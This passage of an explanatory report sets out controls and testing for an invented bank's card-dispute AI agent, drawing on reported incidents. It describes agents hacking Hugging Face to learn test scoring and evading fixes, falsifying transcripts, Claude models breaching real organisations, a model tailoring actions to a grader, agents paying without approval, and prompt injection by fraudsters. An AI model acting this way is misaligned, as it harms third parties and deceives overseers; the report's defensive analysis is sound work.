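OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

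The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although they reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give its formal start as 26 June, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI ran its investigation. The evidence for the missed warning in May therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, which is probably reliable because a company has little reason to invent its own failure.

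The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A bank could not assume that an agent's account of what happened overnight was accurate.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. It had believed that its tests had no internet access and had told the models so, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open.

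Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of records from 141,006 test runs. Staff started the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. By the time it published on 30 July, it had made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

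Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that it had found no others as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although the evidence was in Anthropic's files the whole time.

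Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the episodes with altered evidence and concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. An examiner should expect similar revisions to a bank's first incident report on an agent. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

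#### How far this applies to a bank

Both developers had told their models to attack something and had removed safeguards used in their released products. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. These incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent that settles card disputes would behave this way, and nobody has measured that rate.

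The incidents are better evidence about the firms, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both employ specialists in this technology, yet both were wrong for months about what their agents could reach. Anthropic had not checked every route to the internet. OpenAI had tested its environment, but its agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A bank that tells its supervisor "the agent has no access to that system" should expect the examiner to ask how the bank knows and when it last checked.

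### What the cases share

In all four cases the evidence of a problem existed before anyone acted on it.

| Case | Earliest sign in the firm's records | When the firm recognised the problem | Who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 08:01, the first of 97 emails | About 09:30, when the market opened | Senior staff who saw the position growing |
| Citigroup | 08:56, the 711 warnings | 09:07 | The trader who had made the error |
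| OpenAI | Late May 2026 | 19 and 20 July 2026 | OpenAI's security team, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | Anthropic's staff, searching old records |

Knight's emails went to people who had no instruction to read them, and Citigroup's alerts went to a desk that was covering for another. More alerts would not have helped much, because neither firm had a rule about who had to act on a particular signal and how fast, or a way for the signal to stop the process by itself. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for the most severe alerts. Staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes would be too long for the dispute agent, which would overpay about $30,000 in that time at the rate of the 02:00 failure.

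Three of the firms had also repaired an earlier fault too narrowly. Knight corrected only one system after the test-data accident. The authority found common features in a series of trading incidents at Citigroup from 2018 onwards. OpenAI rebuilt a system on 8 July without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and the agents were active in it again the same day. A supervisor reading a bank's incident log can check for this by asking, after each entry, what else could fail in the same way.

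The penalties against Knight and Citigroup concerned conventional software, so they are precedents for AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is fairly strong because the supervisors' main findings were about missing limits, alerts that nobody acted on, inadequate testing and weak reviews. None of these findings depended on how the software chose its next step, so a supervisor could make them about an AI agent without establishing why the model acted as it did.

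### Where the trading precedent fails

An order to trade shares has a price and a size. Software can reject a $444 billion order on size alone, whatever the trader intended, and it can check the order's price against the market price. The trading controls suit refunds well because a refund also has a size.

Many of the agent's other actions have no comparable check. When it refuses a $40 claim, no money leaves the bank, so no payment limit applies. An agent that refused every claim would pass all the checks in the payment system, and the night's total would look like a saving. A count of refusals would catch that, because it would show 4,000 instead of the usual 600, but it would not catch 30 extra wrong refusals, which could easily be ordinary nightly variation. Letters are even harder to check, because software can confirm that a letter went to the right address but can't reliably detect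 whether it misstates the customer's right to appeal.

Trading errors are also quick to value and can be reversed at a cost. Knight could close its unwanted share positions and work out its loss. But a bank can't take back a letter that disclosed one customer's purchases to another.

Finally, Knight's router repeated one action and did not look for alternatives, so a working limit on outgoing orders would have stopped it. The agents at OpenAI tried other routes when one was closed, including after the security team had rebuilt the system. A dispute agent may never do this, but designers built trading limits for faulty software and careless traders. A bank that copies those limits needs separate evidence that they hold when an agent looks for a way around them.

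The bank can narrow these gaps by giving the agent fewer kinds of action. If the agent pays clear claims, leaves proposed refusals for the clerks and sends only letters staff wrote in advance, software can check the amount, recipient and text of nearly everything it completes overnight. The trading precedent would then cover most of the process. If the agent also refuses claims and writes its own letters, the bank needs other evidence for those actions, and the supervisors' experience with trading helps little in deciding what would be enough.

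## How are limits built so that they hold without a person?

A limit holds without a person when ordinary software checks every action before it takes effect and the agent has no other way to get the same result. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because it was not connected to the program sending the orders. The invented bank can avoid this by designing the limits together with the agent's job, starting with a written description of the job.

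### Purpose, identity and permissions

The statement for the dispute agent might fit on one page. The agent settles card disputes of up to $200 between 22:00 and 06:00. It may open the file of a customer with an open dispute, look up the payment, ask the merchant for evidence, propose a refund or a refusal, and send letters that staff wrote in advance. Software blocks everything else. A list of forbidden actions would be weaker, because it would cover only what somebody had foreseen. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent pursuing its goal can take an unexpected action that creates vulnerabilities, which may be hard to spot in real time. For example, the dispute agent might change a customer's address to get a returned letter delivered.

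The agent also needs its own identity, meaning an account in the bank's systems that no person or other program uses. If it shared a login with the fraud team's software, the records would not show which of them had opened a customer's file, and the bank could not block one without blocking the other. In *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the FSB's June draft, Stephen T, an independent specialist in fraud and financial crime, recommends giving each agent a unique identity, an accountable owner and credentials (the digital keys a program presents to other systems) that expire. The response also recommends checking, at or near the moment of each action, that nobody has revoked the credential. A credential that the bank issued at 22:00 and revoked at 02:00 may still look unexpired at 03:00.

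The agent should have only the access its job requires. This is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB's draft applies it to agents and their sub-agents, with permissions that a firm can change or revoke in real time. For each case, the invented bank might issue a new credential that opens one customer's file and expires after ten minutes.

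Least agency, a newer term that the FSB takes up in its final report, applies similar thinking to autonomy. An agent should have no more freedom to decide and act alone than its task needs. Two agents with identical permissions can differ greatly in agency. One can request a refund only after a fixed sequence of checks, while the other decides which checks to make and whether to try again if a payment seems to have failed. A bank that applied only least privilege could still let its agent decide how to use the few tools it has. To reduce the dispute agent's agency, the bank could have an ordinary program look up the payment, since that step comes first in every case and involves no judgement.

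### Why an instruction in a prompt is weaker evidence

The bank could write "never refund more than $200" in the agent's prompt, the model's written instructions. The model would usually comply, but it also reads text from strangers, and a fraudster could write in a complaint that the bank had raised the limit to $2,000 for this customer. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants text so that a model will treat it as an instruction.

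The FSB's final report includes a case from a large life insurer where, according to DIGIT, tests found that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A prompt forbidding those actions would have relied on the same model that the testers had manipulated.

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 test disputes and the agent obeys the $200 instruction in all of them. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 12 disputes on a normal night. Even that figure assumes that real complaints resemble the test cases and that the model stays the same. A hard limit in the payment software compares two numbers, so the wording of the complaint has no effect on it. The software may contain a mistake, such as failing to add up two refunds on one case, but an engineer can find it by reading a few lines of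 code, which nobody can do with a model.

Ramasamy S, who also responded to the FSB, cites a 2026 analysis in which Sudjianto concluded that the weakest control the system's builders left out limits how well controls written as prompts can work, however sophisticated the prompt. The bank should still put the $200 rule in the prompt, because an agent that knows the rule will send fewer proposals that the software has to reject. But the instruction adds little to the evidence that the limit held.

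### Separating the proposal from the payment

Banks have long had one person enter a large payment and another release it. The dispute agent can work the same way, with ordinary software in place of the second person. The agent submits a dispute number and an amount, and a separate payment program decides whether to pay. The agent has no credentials for the payment system.

The payment program looks up the dispute in the bank's own records. It checks that the dispute is open and that the amount is not more than the disputed charge or more than $200. It then sends the money only to the card that the merchant charged. A fraudster who deceives the agent might win a false claim but could not redirect anyone else's refund.

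This program can also prevent the failure at 02:00, when late confirmations led the agent to pay each customer five times. It records the dispute number before it sends any money, and rejects any further refund with that number even if no confirmation has arrived. If a customer is owed a second refund, a clerk can release it in the morning.

A second AI model would be a weaker safeguard than the payment program. Stephen T points out that a monitoring agent built on the same or a similar model can have the same failings as the agent it monitors, so one misleading complaint might cause both to make a mistake.

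The checks must also cover every way the agent can move money. If the limits applied only to card refunds, but the agent could also credit a customer's current account as a goodwill gesture, a faulty or manipulated agent could pay out more than the limits allow without breaking any rule in the software.

### How much can the bank lose in a night?

With only the $200 limit on each refund, and one refund per dispute, refunds could total $800,000 in a night. If the payment program also rejects any refund that would take the night's total above $150,000, the bank can pay out no more than that, whatever the agent proposes, and the usual $120,000 in refunds can still go through.

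That bound depends on how the program counts. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could pay $150,000 just before midnight and another $150,000 just after. Parallel payments can also exceed the limit. Suppose 100 copies of the agent work at once and each proposes a $200 refund when only $200 remains. If the program checks all 100 proposals before it updates the total, it will pay nearly $20,000 too much. To prevent this, the program has to reserve the money for each refund at the moment it approves the refund.

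The bank also needs a limit on the number of refunds. A fault that paid $1 to each of 100,000 customers would cost $100,000 and stay within the nightly total, but a limit of 4,500 refunds would stop it early.

A rate limit caps what the agent can pay in an hour. The agent usually pays $15,000 an hour, so the bank might set the limit at $25,000. Without the check for duplicates, the agent would pay out $75,000 an hour after the failure at 02:00 and reach that limit at 02:20, after $20,000 in overpayments. The rate limit saves money only if payments then stay off until a person restarts them. If the program starts again at 03:00, and again each hour, it reaches the nightly limit at 05:12 and the overpayments come to $72,000, the same as with the nightly limit alone.

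#### What the bound leaves out

The nightly limit of $150,000 is $30,000 above the normal total. A fault that added $7.50 to each of 4,000 refunds would stay within the limit every night and cost almost $11 million in a year. A weekly limit of $900,000, against the usual $840,000, would reduce the possible excess from $210,000 a week to $60,000. Neither limit would detect a fault that left the total unchanged, such as one that paid fraudsters and refused honest customers the same amount.

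The nightly total does not limit wrongful refusals either, so a bank that lets the agent refuse claims by itself needs a separate cap on refusals. If the agent usually refuses 600 claims a night, the bank might allow 700 and send any further refusals to a clerk, although some of the 700 could still be wrong.

A dollar limit does not naturally apply to the disclosure of data. FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment* quotes the FSB's draft on the danger that an agent with a minor task may still have access to sensitive data. A $30 dispute is a minor task, but the customer's file may show where they shop, worship or receive medical treatment. A separate credential for each case limits the agent to about 4,000 files a night, instead of every customer's file. Letters written in advance make it harder for the agent to send the files' contents to someone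 else.

### Triggers that hold a case for a person

The approval triggers the FSB recommends can work overnight only if they use facts the agent cannot influence. If the agent labels each case "simple" or "doubtful" and the software holds only the doubtful ones, the software won't hold a case when the agent mistakes a doubtful case for a simple one. The payment program should instead work out the number of recent refunds or the size of the claim from the bank's own records. Only a clerk should be able to release a case the program has held.

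Too many triggers would recreate the problem of clerks who approve everything. If the software holds 400 cases a night and each takes two minutes to review, two clerks can finish them in a day. But Stephen T describes how criminals might overload reviewers with harmless-looking requests to train them to approve by reflex. A sudden rise in held cases should therefore stop the agent from taking new ones.

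### The safe state and the kill switch

The bank must decide in advance what happens when part of the system fails. In the dispute agent's safe state, no money moves, cases stay open and the records survive. If the payment program cannot read the night's total, it should pay nothing instead of treating the total as zero. Citigroup's software made a similar substitution when it replaced a missing price with minus one. If the log stops accepting entries, payments should stop too, since the bank could not account for them later.

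The bank's deadline for refunding unauthorised payments keeps running while the process is stopped. The safe state therefore has to include a list of urgent cases for clerks to take over in the morning.

A kill switch puts the process into the safe state on demand. A button that asks the agent to stop would depend on the agent's cooperation, so the switch should work through other systems. At the invented bank it might do four things:

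1. Tell the payment program to reject all new proposals.
2. Cancel refunds that are still in the queue.
3. Revoke all of the agent's credentials, including those of any sub-agents.
4. Close the connections that the agent already has open.

Banks can easily miss the last two steps. Stephen T writes that "deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation" (tokens are a type of credential). If the switch only prevented the agent from getting new credentials, the old ones would work for up to ten more minutes. During the 02:00 failure, with no duplicate check, the agent overpays $1,000 a minute, so those ten minutes could cost $10,000 unless the payment program had already stopped paying. The bank should set a maximum time from decision to full stop and run drills to test whether it can meet that limit.

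One person should be able to stop the agent, because waiting for a second signature would delay the stop, and an unnecessary stop does limited harm. Restarting should take two people, one of them from outside the card department. The rate limit and other alarms should be able to stop the agent automatically, since the engineer on call may need ten minutes to reach a keyboard.

Many banks seem unprepared for this. Stephen T cites a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services. About 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk for which their institution was least prepared.

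### Which records prove the limits were in force?

Certavixx Technologies, a technology vendor, complained to the FSB that the FSB's draft practices describe controls but not how a firm or supervisor could verify that they operated. The vendor has a commercial interest in that complaint, but an examiner would have the same difficulty with a file that contained only control designs. The bank needs one record showing that each control existed and another showing that it was in force on the night in question.

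| Control | Record that it existed | Record that it was in force that night |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted actions | Approved statement with a version number | Start-up record naming that version |
| Separate identity | Register entry naming the agent's owner | List of credentials issued and revoked |
| Fewest permissions | Approved permission list | Permissions exported from the access system, with any changes |
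| Hard limits | Change approval for each figure | Configuration exported from the payment program, with any changes |
| Separation of proposal and payment | Approved system design | The payment system's access list, without the agent on it |
| Triggers | Approved rules and thresholds | Rules exported from the payment program, and the cases each one held |
| Safe state | Approved plan for each type of failure | Exported failure settings, and a record of any failures |
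| Kill switch | Written procedure and latest drill report | On-call rota and a check that the switch was connected |

An export taken at 22:00 shows only the limits in force at that moment. An engineer could switch off a limit at 23:00 and restore it at 05:00, and a second export at 06:00 would look the same as the first. So the bank also needs a complete history of changes between the two exports. Stephen T recommends making a change to an agent's limits as easy to detect and attribute as a breach of them, because "a boundary that can be silently rewritten is not a boundary". Neither the agent nor the staff who run it should have permission to change the limits on their own.

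### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Large banks are adopting these controls. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that its practices for governing agents include least-privilege access, enforcement while the agent runs, circuit breakers (automatic stops) and human override. Researchers have measured the effectiveness and drawbacks of some forms of run-time enforcement.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two AI models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot act. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy. The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions.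 It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%.

If the dispute agent lost the same seven percentage points, about 280 more cases a night would go to clerks. At ten minutes each, that is a day's work for six people. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the study used models from early 2025 and did not include card disputes. The guarantee covers the actions an agent takes and where data goes, but not whether the content is true, so a forged delivery record could still lead the agent to reject a valid claim.

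In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun took a simpler approach, closer to the bank's triggers. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking a person. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and added only milliseconds of delay. The researchers also had an AI model write rules. For simulated robots, about 96% of the cases those rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71% of the risky cases. The bank could use a model to suggest rules, but its staff would have to look for any the model had left out.

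### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

An agent that must stop for a person at every step may save a bank very little. If the invented bank held every claim above $20 for a clerk, it would pay for an agent and still need most of its clerks, and customers would wait longer for their money. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can itself create risks, and opposed turning the FSB's practices into prescriptive rules.

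The usual reply is that limits can widen as evidence accumulates. The bank might start by letting the agent pay claims of up to $50 and having clerks review a random sample afterwards. If they check 300 refunds and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 and again find no errors. The bank could then raise the threshold to $100 and have clerks check a new sample from the $50 to $100 range, since larger claims may attract more capable fraudsters. When the bank adopts a new version of the model, it should return the agent to the lower threshold until the new version passes the same checks.

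This reply works for the size of claim that the agent may settle alone, but less well for the nightly limit, which exists to contain a failure that has not happened yet. A hundred good nights are weak evidence against a fault that occurs once in a thousand. The bank may have to raise the $150,000 limit if disputes increase, because at $30 each it allows only 5,000 refunds. Otherwise, the bank should base the limit on how much it can afford to lose in one night, even if the agent has never come close to losing that much.

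## What tests show that the controls work?

The invented bank has to test both its payment program and its agent. The payment program enforces the hard limits and always gives the same answer to the same proposal in the same circumstances, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can show that it works. The agent decides which claims to pay and may decide the same claim differently from one day to the next, so testing it takes thousands of cases and still leaves some doubt.

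### Testing the hard limits

The PCAOB's AS 2201 ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. Asking staff produces the least, followed by watching the control operate, inspecting its records, and re-performing the control, which produces the most. Auditors must test the control directly even if the accounts contain no errors.

Testers re-perform the $200 limit check by sending proposals to a copy of the payment program and seeing which ones it pays. They would try refunds of $200.00 and $200.01, two refunds of $150 on one dispute, and a refund on a closed dispute. They would also send 100 proposals at once when only $200 of the night's allowance remains, and repeat that test many times, because the program may handle simultaneous requests in a different order on each run.

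Under AS 2201, an auditor who has tested an automated control may be able to rely on that test in later years without repeating it. This is called benchmarking, and it is reasonable because software should keep working the same way until somebody changes it. The auditor still has to confirm that the control has not changed, and keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. AS 2201 covers public companies' accounts, so a bank doesn't have to apply it to refund limits, but the same reasoning works well there. Once the bank has tested the $200 limit, much of its evidence is about who can change the payment program.

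The figures the program reads matter as much as its code. PCAOB gives the example of software that calculates interest from a table of rates. If the table is wrong, the interest will be wrong too. The bank's $150,000 nightly limit may be stored in a similar table. A control can also depend on an assumption that stops being true, such as every amount in a file being positive. If the bank started recording recovered refunds as negative amounts, each one would lower the night's total and let the agent pay out more than $150,000, even though nobody had changed the limit.

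AS 2201 sets no date for repeating the original test. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says that three years is generally appropriate, but that auditors typically can't use benchmarking in high-risk areas such as revenue. The bank's tests take seconds, so it may as well run most of them every evening before the agent starts.

### Why one test of the agent can't stand for many

Benchmarking depends on the program treating the same input the same way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off the deliberate randomness in models' word choice wherever the supplier allowed it, but the agents' results still varied from run to run. The researchers point to causes such as rounding in the computers' arithmetic and how busy the servers are.

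Even a perfectly repeatable agent would receive new complaints. The payment program treats every amount above $200 alike, so a few tests around that figure cover the rest. But one complaint about a late parcel can't represent all the others, because an extra sentence may change the right decision. It is also harder to confirm that nothing has changed, because the bank can record the supplier's version name for the model but usually can't inspect the model itself.

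### How many clean cases are enough?

The bank can still use statistics to put an upper bound on the agent's error rate. Suppose that the agent decides a fraction p of disputes wrongly and that the cases are independent. The chance that n test cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the bank sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

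Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

| Independent cases with no errors | Error rate the result still allows | Wrong decisions at that rate | Nights needed to collect the cases |
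|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 40 a night | Less than one |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 a night | Less than one |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 every 5 nights | 7.5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 25 nights | 75 |

A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A bank that finds one error in 3,000 cases can claim a rate below about 0.16%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 4,700 cases with no further errors. If the bank corrects the agent, it can't drop the failed case and count the other 2,999, because those cases tested the agent before the correction.

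Good agents will often fail a test that demands no errors. If an agent's true error rate is 0.05%, half the rate the bank is trying to show, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. The bank should set the number of cases and the pass mark before testing, because otherwise it may be tempted to keep testing until the figures look right.

### What breaks the calculation

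The 3/n rule fails if the cases resemble one another too closely. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four AI models 50 tasks in two simulated banks and had each model attempt every task eight times. On the 25 tasks that involved no further conversation with the user, GPT-6.1 Sol did best, completing 55% of its 200 attempts in full. If those attempts had been independent, the 95% range would have been about 48% to 62%. Because they covered only 25 different tasks, Rupawalla calculated a wider range, 39.5% to 70%.

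If the invented bank made 3,000 test cases by rewording 100 complaints 30 times each, the tests might provide little more evidence than 100 cases would. The bound would then be closer to 3%, or 120 wrong decisions a night.

Some faults also affect a whole night at once, as the late payment confirmations did. Seventy-five nights without a fault contain 300,000 disputes but provide only 75 tests for such a fault. It could still occur on about 4% of nights, which is more than once a month.

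The disputes change too. A test on June's cases includes few of the late-parcel disputes common in December, and fraudsters who find a story that works will use it again. The count of nights also restarts with each new model, so if the supplier replaces the model every two months, the bank will never collect 75 nights on one version.

Finally, checkers can miss errors. If they catch only one in five, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a claim that the error rate is at most 0.5%, or 20 wrong decisions a night. Checking all 300,000 decisions from 75 nights, at two minutes each, would take 10,000 hours. A bank can't rely on a lack of complaints instead, since customers who wrongly receive a refund rarely complain.

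### From written cases to real money

The cheapest way for the bank to collect cases is to build a test set of disputes that staff have written or adapted, each with an agreed right answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 draft by Hsu (a former acting head of the OCC), Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes a standard form of evidence for financial firms' agents. It recommends that a test set include routine and difficult cases, requests outside the agent's job, hidden instructions, out-of-date records and failures of tools or networks. It also recommends setting minimum results in advance, so that a good average can't make up for failing a critical safety test.

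An agent may behave differently if it thinks a case is a test. While Rupawalla was developing Bank-World, one model was about to pay a $204 credit as a single sum, but split the payment after reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". In another run, an agent described an email as "likely planted". Using real cases avoids some of this problem.

Replaying past disputes lets the bank test the agent on real complaints at little cost. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes between letting the agent call live systems again and giving it stored responses. Stored responses suit old disputes better, because the customer's account will have changed since. But the agent may ask a merchant something that no clerk asked, so the test needs a rule for questions with no stored response. The clerks' decisions weren't always right, so when the agent and a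 clerk disagree, an experienced person should decide between their answers without knowing which came from the agent.

Running the agent in parallel with clerks gives stronger evidence, because the agent faces current disputes and fraudsters. The payment program records what the agent proposes but pays nothing, and clerks decide the same cases without seeing the proposals. However, this test would not have revealed the failure at 02:00, because a program that pays nothing receives no late payment confirmations.

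A staged release uses real money on a small scale. If the agent settles 100 disputes a night at $30 each, paying every customer five times would overpay customers by $12,000, compared with $480,000 if the same fault affected all 4,000 disputes. The bank now learns how customers, merchants and the payment system react. The drawback is that 3,000 cases take 30 nights at that pace.

### Attacks and drills

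The methods above mostly measure how the agent handles ordinary work. In adversarial testing, people try to make the agent fail, for example with a forged delivery record or a complaint that contains false instructions. The 3/n rule doesn't help here, because an attacker looks for one case that fails and then repeats it. If the testers find nothing, the bank's file should record how skilled they were and how long they tried.

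The bank should attack the hard limits separately. Testers can replace the agent with a program that makes the worst proposals they can think of, such as splitting a $300 refund, sending thousands of requests at once or trying every other account the agent can reach. The bank can then test its limits without predicting how a misbehaving agent would act.

Drills test whether the bank can stop the agent and carry on without it. Stephen T noted that none of the FSB's draft case studies covered a full exercise, from detecting the fault and deciding to act, through revoking credentials and confirming that the agent has stopped, to the review afterwards. At the invented bank, someone might raise the alarm at 02:00 on an unannounced night. The drill should establish:

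- when the last payment left, according to the payment system's own records
- whether a credential issued just before the alarm still opens a customer's file
- whether the clerks received the urgent cases and could settle them before the deadline.

A drill on a copy of the system can't show whether the engineer on call will wake up. Even after 12 successful monthly drills, the chance of failure could still be as high as 22%. The software part of the kill switch, including its automatic triggers, is easier to test because the bank can run it every evening.

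### How consistently do agents repeat a task?

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They scored consistency on each task from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent always succeeded or always failed and 0 means it succeeded half the time. Four successes in five runs score 0.36. Across models released from March 2024 to May 2026, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

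On the airline tasks in Princeton's public leaderboard, GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time and scored 0.795 for consistency, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5, released four months later, succeeded 79.5% of the time but scored only slightly higher for consistency, at 0.829, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Bank-World is closer to the invented bank's business. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 55% of its single-turn attempts, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 8 of the 25 tasks. Nine other tasks required approval before an agent acted. Rupawalla checked the 255 attempts at these in which an agent went ahead, and in 41 of them the agent had no approval or used the wrong amount. One of the four models, Grok 4.7, made no such error. Rupawalla concludes that "agents should not yet be used unsupervised for financial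 workflows".

That conclusion is too broad for a process with good hard limits. Ordinary software that compared each payment with the approved amount could have blocked all 41. Many of the tasks were also far more complicated than a $30 card dispute. Other errors would have been harder to block. In 27 of 32 attempts at one task, the models deducted fees from a customer's credit and also billed them as separate charges. The customer was charged twice, though each step could look reasonable by itself.

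Such figures also go out of date quickly. In March, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) found in *τ-Knowledge* that even leading models completed only about 25.5% of a different set of bank-support tasks on the first attempt, so a bank needs current results from testing its own agent on its own disputes.

The number of runs also affects the result. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent which gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in all three of three runs in 73% of cases, but in all eight of eight runs in only about 43%. A supplier that reports "full agreement" should therefore say how many times it ran each case.

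Agents can also reach the same decision by different routes. In July, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two models on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases, running each model three times per case. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs on a case gave its most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common sequence of steps, including what the agent looked up and what it found. In one case, all three runs passed the problem to a person. Two found a record of 50 similar cases, while the third searched with a slightly different term and found nothing. The difference was harmless there, but a dispute agent that missed a customer's earlier claims might pay a fraudster.

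A consistent agent may be wrong every time. In a further test, Khatchadourian had two AI checkers decide whether to allow, block or review proposed bank actions under explicit rules. The more consistent checker gave its most common answer 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its answers matched the rules. The other was less consistent, at 93.1%, but matched the rules 82.6% of the time.

### A stricter answer from medicines regulators

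EU medicines regulators have proposed keeping AI models with variable outputs out of critical tasks. Annex 22 is a planned addition on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which medicine factories follow. The draft of July 2025 covers only static models, which no longer learn once in use, with deterministic outputs, meaning that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, quotes the draft's position that other models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The software vendor Scilife explains that these are uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The exclusion covers large language models, the kind of AI behind the dispute agent.

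The regulators may soften this exclusion. Respondents to the consultation supported some use of generative AI, and the European Medicines Agency arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 as part of reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), Cuddy said that the drafting group would have to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact on the product rather than on whether its output is deterministic. The agency's inspectors aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The annex appears to still be a draft, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) treated it as one when updated on 19 October.

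If a bank supervisor copied the 2025 draft, the dispute agent might still collect records, but a clerk or a deterministic model would have to decide the claims. The bank could then rerun any past decision and get the same answer, which would help it investigate complaints. But future complaints would still be new, so the bank would need the same 3,000 cases without an error to support an error rate of 0.1%. The model-risk rules in Britain, the United States and Canada do not restrict decisions in this way. Because ordinary software can often limit the harm from an agent's mistakes, a rule based on possible harm seems better for small refunds than the draft's restriction.

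### When to test again

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally invalidate an agent's existing evidence, including a new kind of use, more consequential actions, wider access, loss of a critical control, and a model change that could alter the tested behaviour. Smaller changes may need only some of the tests. A reasonable schedule for the invented bank might look like this.

| Change | Tests of the limits and kill switch | Tests of the agent's judgement |
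|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat the attacks on the limits | Start the count of clean cases again |
| Staff edit the agent's instructions | None, if its permissions are the same | Repeat the whole test set and a replay |
| The refund limit rises from $200 to $300 | Test amounts around $300 and recheck the nightly total | Test a new sample of claims between $200 and $300 |
| The agent gains access to another system | Test every route by which it could now move money | Repeat the test set, with new cases for that system |
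| Engineers change the payment program | Repeat all the tests of the limits | Test the agent and the program together |
| A new kind of fraud appears | Check whether the limits would contain it | Add examples and test a fresh sample |
| The on-call team changes | Hold a drill | None |

Even a small edit to the agent's instructions needs a broad test, because the bank can't tell which decisions the edit will affect until it has also run the cases the edit wasn't meant to change. For example, a sentence that tells the agent to be more sympathetic to bereaved customers could also make it more generous to people who falsely say they are bereaved.

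### Who should be independent of whom?

The people who build the agent should not choose the final test cases, decide the right answers or set the pass mark, because they are likely to test for the problems they have already thought of. The bank's risk function could do this, as long as it can delay a launch. It should keep its test cases secret from both the developers and the supplier, because an agent adjusted to pass those cases may be no better at real disputes. Likewise, the engineers who can change the payment program should not be the only source of evidence that nobody has changed it.

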